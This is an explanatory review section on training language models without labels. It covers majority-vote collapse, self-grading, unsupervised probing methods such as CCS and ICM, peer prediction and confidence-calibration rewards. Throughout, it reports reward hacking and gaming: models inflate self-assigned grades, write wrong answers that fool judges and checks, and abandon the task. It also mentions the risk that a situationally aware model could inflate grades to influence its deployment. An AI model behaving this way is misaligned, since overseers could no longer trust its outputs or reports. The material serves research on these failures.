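A more direct approach is to reward variety, most simply by adding an entropy bonus to every prediction. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, no fixed bonus worked. The model still collapsed when the bonus was too small and produced incoherent text when it was too large. The pressure towards collapse changes during training, so a constant bonus can't balance it.

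A bonus for rare answers can work better if it favors them more strongly as the majority grows. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies a bonus of −ln(k/G) for an answer that k of the G samples share, multiplied by a weight c. If k samples give the leading answer and the rest each give a different one, each leading sample earns 1 + c ln(G/k) and each of the others earns c ln G. The leading answer's advantage is therefore 1 − c ln k, which shrinks as its majority grows and can become negative.

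With eight samples, a model close to collapse typically gives the leading answer seven times. The other answer then gets more reward if c is above 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. If c is above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, the leading answer gets less reward even with only two votes. Between these values there is exactly one stable fixed point where the leading answer keeps a share below 1. That share depends on c and the number of samples, so it doesn't show how sure the model originally was or whether the answer is right.

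Ding's bonus rewards entropy in the answers pooled over a batch instead of within each problem, so the model can become certain of each answer as long as "yes" and "no" remain balanced overall. The theory predicts that a weight above one half is always enough to stop a common shift, and the simulations matched this prediction. In the small Transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a weight of one half or more.

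The bonus blocked the shift towards one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. Another shared direction grew instead, pushing some problems towards "yes" and others towards "no", so the networks gave balanced, confident answers that followed an arbitrary rule unrelated to the task. The bonus also assumes that the right answers are balanced, which is often false.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) reports a better outcome in language models with a method that rewards the majority answer but gives more credit to solutions whose reasoning differs from the others. The method also adds an entropy bonus and changes the limits on each update. Entropy and response length fell at first, as they did with majority voting alone, but both later recovered, and so did accuracy on unseen competition problems. Keeping the reasoning varied may therefore be more useful than keeping the answers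 varied, although the method combined all three changes.

### Collapse as a measurement

He et al. also propose using the time to collapse to choose the base model likely to gain most from reinforcement learning with true answers, because training every candidate to find out is expensive. They measure this time by the Model Collapse Step, the step in majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the true answers would give. A model whose confidence is a better guide to correctness should take longer to collapse.

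He and colleagues tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that collapsed later generally gained more on AIME 2024 from training with true answers. The Model Collapse Step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, which compares a model's accuracy in one attempt with its chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Settings that sped up collapse mostly kept the models in the same order, so the test can be short. With the fastest settings, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, for a total of 662. The researchers estimate that this took 1.19 billion tokens, while training all seven on true answers took 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many.

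The correlation is based on only seven models. Three collapsed by step 22 and four lasted at least 112 steps, and the gap between these two groups may account for much of the correlation. The measure is also defined by comparing the model's rewards with the true ones, although He and colleagues describe it as needing no true answers. A developer without an answer key would need some other sign of collapse, such as the same final answer appearing across unrelated problems.

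## What happens when a model grades its own work and the grade is its reward?

A model's grade can be an opinion that it is free to raise, as when it scores its own essay, and training tends to inflate such grades. Grades stay more reliable when they rest on a check that is easier than the task, such as adding up the numbers in a proposed solution to a puzzle, although a model can learn to write wrong answers that pass the check.

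### When raising the grade beats doing the task

Africa and Ting, in a study from the UK AI Security Institute, prove that an agent does best by controlling its reward instead of doing its task under the following conditions. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a measurement of the work, not on the work itself. The agent can always take an action that guarantees a measurement of 1, while every honest action has an expected reward of at most r, which is below 1. Controlling the measurement therefore earns at least 1 − r more in expectation than any honest action.

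The proof compares two total rewards. An agent that always controls the measurement earns the maximum possible, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each reward relative to the one before it. An agent that takes an honest action earns at most r now and at most γ/(1 − γ) later, so its total is at least 1 − r lower.

In self-grading, the model outputs an answer and a grade, and the grade is the reward. An answer that deserves 0.2 earns 1 if the model gives it 1. A good answer graded 1 earns the same, so the theorem predicts that grades will be inflated, but not that answers will be bad. Once the model always gives itself full marks, every answer earns the same reward, so training on that reward won't correct the bad ones.

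Besides the news summaries described earlier, Africa and Ting had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B classify film reviews as positive or negative and do single-digit arithmetic. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. When a model's grade was its reward, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 on film reviews, far less than on summaries. When the models graded themselves but the reward came from the true answers, grades still far exceeded accuracy on summaries, but on the other two tasks they were close to accuracy or below it. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks when it set its own reward, whereas Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

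Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation because an honest attempt has a less certain payoff. The tasks also differ because the excess can't be larger than 1 minus accuracy, which leaves little room for it on tasks the model does well. The summarization figures also depend on a harsh measure, since a good summary may share few words with the reference. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the size of the excess in either one.

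Separating the grade from the reward removed the incentive to inflate grades in these small models. Africa and Ting warn that this separation may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. Their experiment doesn't test this possibility.

### Ranking answers instead of rewarding grades

A developer can use a model's grades without training the model to give higher ones. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each one out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair, and training made the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. If the model raised all its scores equally, the pairs would stay the same, and if it gave every response full marks, there would be no pairs to train on.

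After two rounds of training on its own grades, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Its grades also agreed more with human rankings. However, the grades contained outside information from the start, because Yuan and colleagues had first trained the model on 1,630 example evaluations that agreed with human rankings. The model did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and they expected its gains to level off.

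Later work tried to improve the judging. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. It also describes a method in which the model evaluates its own judgements. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) rewards a model for meeting criteria that it writes itself, but warns that the model could write a few trivial ones, so it adds a reward based on reference criteria.

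### Wrong answers that look right

Using a model's grades only to rank its answers removes the reward for grading more generously, but it still rewards answers that get a better grade than they deserve. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The experiment suppressed the model's reasoning while it wrote its answers, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy was still about 20%.

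Training had changed the answers as well as the judging. A frozen copy of the original model accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after the first round. Other models accepted them too. The table gives the share of the trained model's wrong answers that various judges accepted. The first four rows come from one run on 1,319 test questions, and the last two from a subset of 128.

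| Judge | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| The same model, shown the answer | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger model | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from another developer | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, all agreeing | 55% |
| The same model, told to recompute the answer | 72% |
| The same model, writing its own answer first | 1% |

If a model has accuracy a, and the judge accepts a share t of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, the judge overstates accuracy by (1 − a)f − a(1 − t). This is at most 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy the limit is 0.8, and the judge overstated accuracy by 0.74. When the model reasoned before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the overstatement fell to 0.09.

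For a yes-or-no verdict used as a reward, the average push towards right answers is proportional to a(1 − a)(t − f). The derivation is the same as for the majority vote. During Zhou's training, t − f fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so most of the useful signal disappeared. But the flat accuracy isn't strong evidence on its own, because rewarding the true answers raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

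Freezing the judge doesn't solve the problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models against frozen judges in 12 combinations. The judges accepted a larger share of answers to unseen problems in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 as the judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while acceptance reached 100%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, accuracy stayed flat. One accepted solution correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

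Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less often by the end. Training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points, so the judge's reward probably held that model back. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over equally good ones from elsewhere. It is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), simple comparisons can fail to separate bias from quality, and some researchers avoid this by using tasks with known answers. The paper also cites work linking self-preference to perplexity, which would mean that judges favour text that is predictable to them. The evidence is mixed, since *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*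 (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text in data on how models choose between texts.

When a model grades only its own answers, a fixed bonus for its own work changes nothing, because every answer gets it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the more general point that a constant bias in any judge shifts the scores but can't make them drift away from true quality during training. The harm comes from a bonus that differs between answers. If the judge favours predictable text, self-preference acts as a certainty reward, because the answers the model was already likely to give get higher grades.

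Suppose a model chooses between a better and a worse answer, and let z be the log-odds of the better one. The better answer earns Δ more for quality, but the judge also adds c times the log-probability it gives each answer. If a KL penalty of weight β ties the model to its original log-odds z₀, the best response to a judge with log-odds j is

z = z₀ + (Δ + cj)/β.

With β = 1, Δ = 0.2 and z₀ = −1, the model starts by giving the better answer 27% of the time. Without self-preference (c = 0), training raises this to 31%. With c = 0.5 and a frozen copy as the judge, j stays at −1 and the share falls to 21%. If the live model is the judge, j moves with z, the fixed point becomes (βz₀ + Δ)/(β − c) = −1.6, and the share falls to 17%. Sharing weights amplifies the bias because each update also raises the probability the judge assigns to the favoured answer.

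The slope of this response is c/β. When c is larger than β, the fixed point is unstable and the model moves towards certainty. Zhou and Yuan et al. both used a penalty weight of 0.1, so a fairly weak self-preference could be enough to cause this. This assumes that the judge's preferences exactly follow the model's own writing, which may not be true of real models.

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse the extreme case in which the log-probability is the whole reward. They prove that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over repeated rounds. But they count an update as a failure only if the model gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less. The guarantee therefore covers only consistency, and a model that is certain of a wrong answer counts as a success.

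### When checking is easier than solving

In a Countdown puzzle, the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. Finding it takes some search, but checking it takes two calculations.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on these puzzles with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The judge saw only the final expression, so that the model couldn't persuade it. They tried four checking prompts, and the model learned to exploit three of them. With the most explicit prompt, performance improved by about 20%, as much as with a program that checked the answers exactly.

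He and colleagues tested a similar scheme on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, using 4,000 training puzzles. Around step 200, the share of rewards that matched the true ones fell as the models exploited the check. It then recovered and stayed above one half, while the true reward kept rising. Both models did much better than they did with a certainty reward.

He et al. take the recovery as a sign that the models were learning to solve the puzzles. The rising true reward supports this, but the recovery doesn't show that the check became more reliable, because the share of correct rewards also depends on the model's accuracy. That share is at + (1 − a)(1 − f), where a is the model's accuracy, t is the fraction of right answers the check accepts, and f is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. If t stays at 0.9, a model with 10% accuracy and a check that accepts 30% of wrong answers give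 72% correct rewards. If the model then learns to fool the check, so that it accepts 60% of wrong answers, while accuracy rises to 20%, the share falls to 50%. If accuracy later reaches 60%, the share recovers to 70%, although the check is as easy to fool as before.

In this example, right answers still pass more often than wrong ones, so training keeps favouring them. That is probably why learning continued in the real experiment. A correct expression passes every step of the check, but a wrong one passes only if the model checks it incorrectly. The models may also have become better at arithmetic, and so at checking, but the reported measurements don't separate the two explanations.

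The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy and finished above 80%. Even its starting accuracy was higher than the base model's final accuracy. It succeeded with both prompts that He and colleagues tried, while the base model succeeded only with the more detailed one, which told it to reject invalid expressions immediately and not to look for its own solution. He and colleagues conclude that following instructions is the key to self-checking, which makes sense because the check is a list of instructions. However, the tuned model was also much better at the puzzles from the start, so training had more right answers to reinforce.

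### Where a self-grade can get new information

Grading its own work can improve a model's answers only if the grading uses something that the writing did not, such as an extra calculation. Zhou's most successful judge wrote its own answer first and accepted the writer's answer only if the two matched. The same model got 20% of the problems right as a writer but could solve 93% as a judge, so its grades contained information that the writer's answers lacked. The judge could approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the writer, in which case a majority vote would approve it too.

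The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou tested it on programming tasks, using the judge to pick the best of 16 programs. Writing a solution first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge overstate success slightly more, but it reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overstatement from 38 percentage points to 23.

A factual question may give a model nothing to calculate, but the model may still recognise an answer that it can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. When they trained on other material, their ability to verify the facts also faded more slowly than their ability to state them. When a model can verify a fact but not state it, its own grades could help it learn to produce the fact.

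This advantage can also preserve outdated beliefs. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a factual question and continued training, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Using that judgement as the reward would reinforce both answers.

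## Can internal consistency single out what a model believes?

When a model grades its own work, it judges one answer at a time. Judging many related statements provides more information, because some combinations of verdicts can't all be right. If a model has coherent beliefs, it might be possible to find them without labels by searching for a consistent set of verdicts. But many sets of verdicts are consistent, and most of them don't match what the model believes.

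### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for such verdicts in a model's activations. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a linear probe and leaves the model unchanged, so the search can't alter the model's beliefs. It has four steps:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
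2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions. This removes the difference that comes from the last word itself.
4. Train the probe to turn each activation into a probability that the version is true.

The training uses no labels. If the probe gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ and the "No" version a probability p⁻, the loss for that question is the sum of two terms:

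- The consistency loss, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1.
- The confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is zero when at least one version has a probability of 0.

A probe that answers 0.5 to everything has zero consistency loss, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but its confidence loss is 0.25. If it moves to 0.6 and 0.4, the consistency loss stays at zero and the confidence loss falls to 0.16. Both losses are zero only when the answers are 1 and 0. The confidence loss wouldn't be enough on its own, because a probe could reduce it to zero by calling both versions false.

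Subtracting the averages also stops the probe from answering "Yes" to every question. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability. After step 3, this sum has the same average over the "Yes" versions as over the "No" versions, so it can't be high for every "Yes" version and low for every "No" version.

The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment that balanced their answers, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by showing them questions with wrong answers. UnifiedQA's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on that model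 went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In UnifiedQA at least, the probe was detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

### Other properties with zero loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For any such property, a probe can give the "Yes" version of a question a probability of 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and do the reverse for the "No" version. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero.

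Consider four questions: whether cats are mammals, whether 7 × 8 is 54, whether Lyon is the capital of France, and whether ice floats on water. Suppose the prompts mention that a character called Alice answered "yes" to the first two and "no" to the others. The table gives the probability of the "Yes" version. In the first four rows, the "No" version gets the remaining probability.

| What the probe reports | Cats | 7 × 8 | Lyon | Ice | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
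|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of the truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's opinion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the question contains a number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half for both versions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Zero for both versions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four yes-or-no questions can be answered in 16 ways, and all 16 have zero loss. Subtracting the averages rules out the two in which every answer is the same, leaving 14.

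The theorem shows that these probes exist, but it doesn't show that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. However, activations often have thousands of dimensions, and with few enough questions a linear probe can match almost any pattern. Something other than the minimum of the loss must therefore determine which property the probe finds.

### What the probes found

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts. In one experiment, they gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and used probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, detected the added word perfectly. When the prompts instead gave Alice's opinion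 of each review, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

In a subtler version, the prompt stated that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it never gave her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced Alice's wrong answers for company texts, although they did well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods stayed accurate here.

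Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the last word of the prompt. Either way, it wasn't measuring the model's view of the review.

CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most and does not use consistency. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B, on five datasets where CCS worked well. With only the confidence loss, accuracy averaged from 81% to 100%, close to that of full CCS. With only the consistency loss, it averaged from 60% to 70%, and it stayed low when they blocked the one-half solution in other ways. The confidence loss must therefore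 do more than exclude that solution. It rewards large differences between activations, so it draws the probe towards whatever property varies most. In carefully paired data that property is often truth, but Alice's opinion can be more prominent.

To remove the distraction, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends step 3 by grouping similar pairs of activations and subtracting the averages within each group. If one group contains all the reviews that Alice called positive, every "positive" version in it agrees with her, so subtracting the average removes that agreement. But if a group contains only reviews that are actually positive, the same subtraction can remove the difference between true and false versions.

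Another reply, from Burns in 2022, is that few properties in a model behave like truth, so someone could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model predicts internet text better if it represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. They expect stricter consistency tests to have the same weakness, because a simulated person's beliefs can be as coherent as the model's own.

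### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used the model's predictions instead of a probe to judge which labels fit together. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of true-or-false labels the score

U = α × P − I.

P is the mutual predictability of the labels. The pretrained model predicts each label from a prompt containing all the other labelled examples, and P is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to each label. I counts logical contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" true. The constant α sets the balance between P and I.

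Mutual predictability alone favours giving every example the same label. Suppose there are 100 statements in 50 opposite pairs. If all the labels are "true" and the model predicts each one from the others with probability 0.99, P is 100 × ln 0.99, or about −1. If the labels are correct and the model predicts each with probability 0.9, P is about −10.5, which is worse.

The penalty may not be enough to reverse this. The identical labels contradict each other in all 50 pairs, and the formula counts each contradiction twice, so I is 100. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50, which gives the identical labels a score of about −150 and the correct ones about −527. But they found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly. It starts from a few randomly labelled examples, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. When a new label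 contradicts an old one, the search compares the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and picks the best-scoring one. One statement in each opposite pair must then be labelled false, so identical labels are impossible.

The rule for mathematics was that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. This prevents the degenerate solution of calling every answer true, but the model can still call every answer false.

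ICM has an advantage over CCS in deciding which side is true, because its labels are words whose meanings the model has already learned. For example, "Honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" should have the same label, and the model assigns a higher probability to both being true than to both being false.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on ICM labels, models trained on supplied labels, and CCS. For Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, one person per pair supplied the label. The other supplied labels came from the benchmarks' answer keys.

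| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

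ICM failed when the researchers wanted labels based on an arbitrary preference. They presented pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better. ICM did no better than chance, because coherence can bring out the model's own idea of a good poem but can't reveal the researchers' unstated preference.

### How much coherence contributed

Much simpler methods get most of the same gains. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, put examples with random labels in the prompt. This closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the model's performance with no examples and with many correct ones, probably because even wrongly labelled examples show the model what the task is. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples (bootstrapping) and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100% of it.

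They also found that the TruthfulQA result benefited from the answer key. The consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label exactly when their true labels matched. If the model recognised one false answer, the rule could therefore correct its labels for the others. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% but then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, so someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the search.

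With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, true labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The simple methods mostly didn't improve, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy when the model kept producing new labels as it trained. Using a fixed set of labels avoided the collapse, as it did with majority votes, but didn't produce the improvement seen with true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this scale.

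Standard benchmarks also make the search easier than it would be in practice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, which they used as a cheaper alternative to ICM, under three harder conditions:

- **A more prominent property than truth.** When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
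- **Unbalanced examples.** When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no unsupervised method reached an AUROC above 0.75 for telling safe commands from malicious ones.
- **Questions without a factual answer.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about mathematics. Bootstrapping ended up treating all politically liberal answers as correct, according to Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

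Combining many probes avoided the political distraction but failed on another dataset. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no labels to check the results.

### Peer prediction

Economists face a similar problem when they pay people for reports that nobody can check. One method, peer prediction, pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. In the original version, the organiser knows how people's experiences are related, uses each report to forecast the other person's report, and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

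Suppose two diners each have a good or a bad meal with equal probability, and their experiences match 80% of the time. The organiser forecasts that one diner will say "good" with probability 0.8 if the other says "good", and 0.2 if the other says "bad". If one diner is honest, the other's average logarithmic score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, for honesty and −1.33 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither diner can gain by changing strategy alone.

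But if both diners always say "good", each scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, and a diner who switched to "bad" would score −1.61, so this is also an equilibrium. It scores higher than honesty, even though the answers carry no information about the food. If both diners swap the words "good" and "bad", each scores −0.50, the same as when both are honest.

Later work made uninformative reports less attractive. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, for two symmetric signals, a carefully chosen scoring rule helps make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), the uninformative equilibrium still exists, but it pays only the first participant.

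The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know how experiences are related. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. Accurate predictions earn money, and so do answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of people give an answer and the typical prediction was 20%, that answer earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the ratio is 1 and the payment is zero.

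Swapped labels are harder to exclude. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that when the organiser doesn't know how people's experiences are related, many mechanisms can't pay strictly more for honesty than for certain equilibria in which people consistently relabel what they saw. CCS has the same ambiguity between truth and its opposite. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a counterpart to Alice's opinion, noting that people may do better by coordinating on an unintended signal than by reporting truthfully. For example, two essay graders could agree more often by judging length than by judging quality.

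*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. An answer scores higher the more it helps another model, the expert, predict a third model's answer. The score is the log-probability the expert assigns to the third model's answer when it sees the first answer, minus the log-probability it assigns when it doesn't. Training on this score restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.

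They prove that honesty is an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff if all the models share the same prior beliefs and the experts also report honestly. The proof treats the experts as players who respond to what the others do. In the diners' case, an expert that knows both diners always say "good" predicts this with certainty, so the score is zero, compared with 0.19 for honesty. A frozen expert that still expects honest diners would give a score of ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, so the uninformative reports would score higher than honest ones. The experiment trained on a stored set of answers, so it didn't test whether models would learn to exploit a frozen expert this way.

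### What selects the truth

Coherence can exclude scattered errors as well as contradictions. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, changed ICM's labels at random until they were equally accurate but less coherent. On two opinion surveys, a model given these labels as examples scored about eight percentage points lower than one given the original labels.

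But internal consistency can't show which of several coherent viewpoints a model believes. Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to label survey questions as Democrats, Republicans or Independents would answer them. With those labels as examples, the model predicted the groups' answers to other questions with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% when the examples had true labels. These were predictions of what each group thinks, not claims that the group is right, but they show how easily one model can produce the rival viewpoints that worried Farquhar and colleagues, depending on the prompt.

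Consistency selects the truth if we also assume that the model already finds true answers, taken together, more probable than any rival set. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a version of this assumption precise in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, where they define coherence as the joint probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers. They prove that, when some labels are available, the best guarantee of this kind comes from the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generated the right answers. In practice this is a pretrained model, so its training text provides the missing supervision. The case with no labels rests on a conjecture. If the training text makes a popular misconception more probable than the truth, coherence will favour the misconception.

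In principle, a few labels could rule out most coherent sets of answers. If 1,000 sets remain and each label eliminates half of them, ten labels leave about one. But a label can only separate sets that disagree on that question. The set of answers people believe and the set of true answers disagree only on questions people get wrong, and people would label those questions incorrectly.

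## Can a model be trained to state its own confidence truthfully?

Even if a search for consistent answers finds what a model believes, it doesn't show how sure the model is. A model can state its confidence, for example by adding "60%" to an answer, but training can improve these statements only if there is something to check them against. Researchers use either how consistently the model answers or whether its answer is correct.

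In the earlier example, the model answered 1648 in 60 of 100 samples. Suppose it answered 1658 in the other 40, and 1658 is right. The answer 1648 then has an agreement of 0.6 but a correctness of 0. Only correctness requires an answer key. Some researchers combine the two by measuring the fraction of samples that are right, which is 0.4 here.

Both targets change as the model learns. If training sharpens the model until it always answers 1648, agreement rises to 1 and a stored label of 60% becomes false. A model scored on predicting its agreement can therefore do well by always giving the same answer. Correctness also depends on which answer the model gives. A model can't always produce a right answer, but it can almost always produce a wrong one, so if it is scored on predicting its correctness, it can give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state a confidence of zero.

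Any particular answer is either right or wrong, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a predictor with limited information can still be uncertain about a settled fact. The most accurate confidence it can state is the share of right answers among all the cases it can't tell apart. If 60% of the answers in those cases are right, for example, the most accurate confidence is 60%.

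### When deliberate error pays

Let p be the chance that the model's best attempt is right, let c be its stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer it gives is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward is only the negative squared error, −(c − y)², an honest attempt with c = p earns −p(1 − p) on average. A deliberately wrong answer with c = 0 earns 0, the maximum reward.

Damani and colleagues add 1 to the reward for a right answer, which makes the reward y − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. If the model tries to answer correctly and states its true probability of being right, p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p and is never lower than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.

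If the squared error has weight w, an honest attempt earns p − wp(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/w. A deliberate error always earns 0, so with w = 2 it beats an honest attempt on every question that the model has less than an even chance of getting right. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score at weight 1 raises this threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt.

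| Reward | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error alone | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Correctness and squared error, equal weight | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correctness and squared error, w = 2 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

In all these cases, greater accuracy raises an honest model's expected reward as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Suppose a right answer stated with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), and the expected reward is highest when c equals p, the true probability of being right. The slope of the honest reward with respect to p is then f(p) − g(p), because a small change in c from the best report has no first-order effect on the expected reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement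 learning for confidence calibration*, prove that it is enough to check that f exceeds g at the lowest confidence the model can state, where the gap is smallest.

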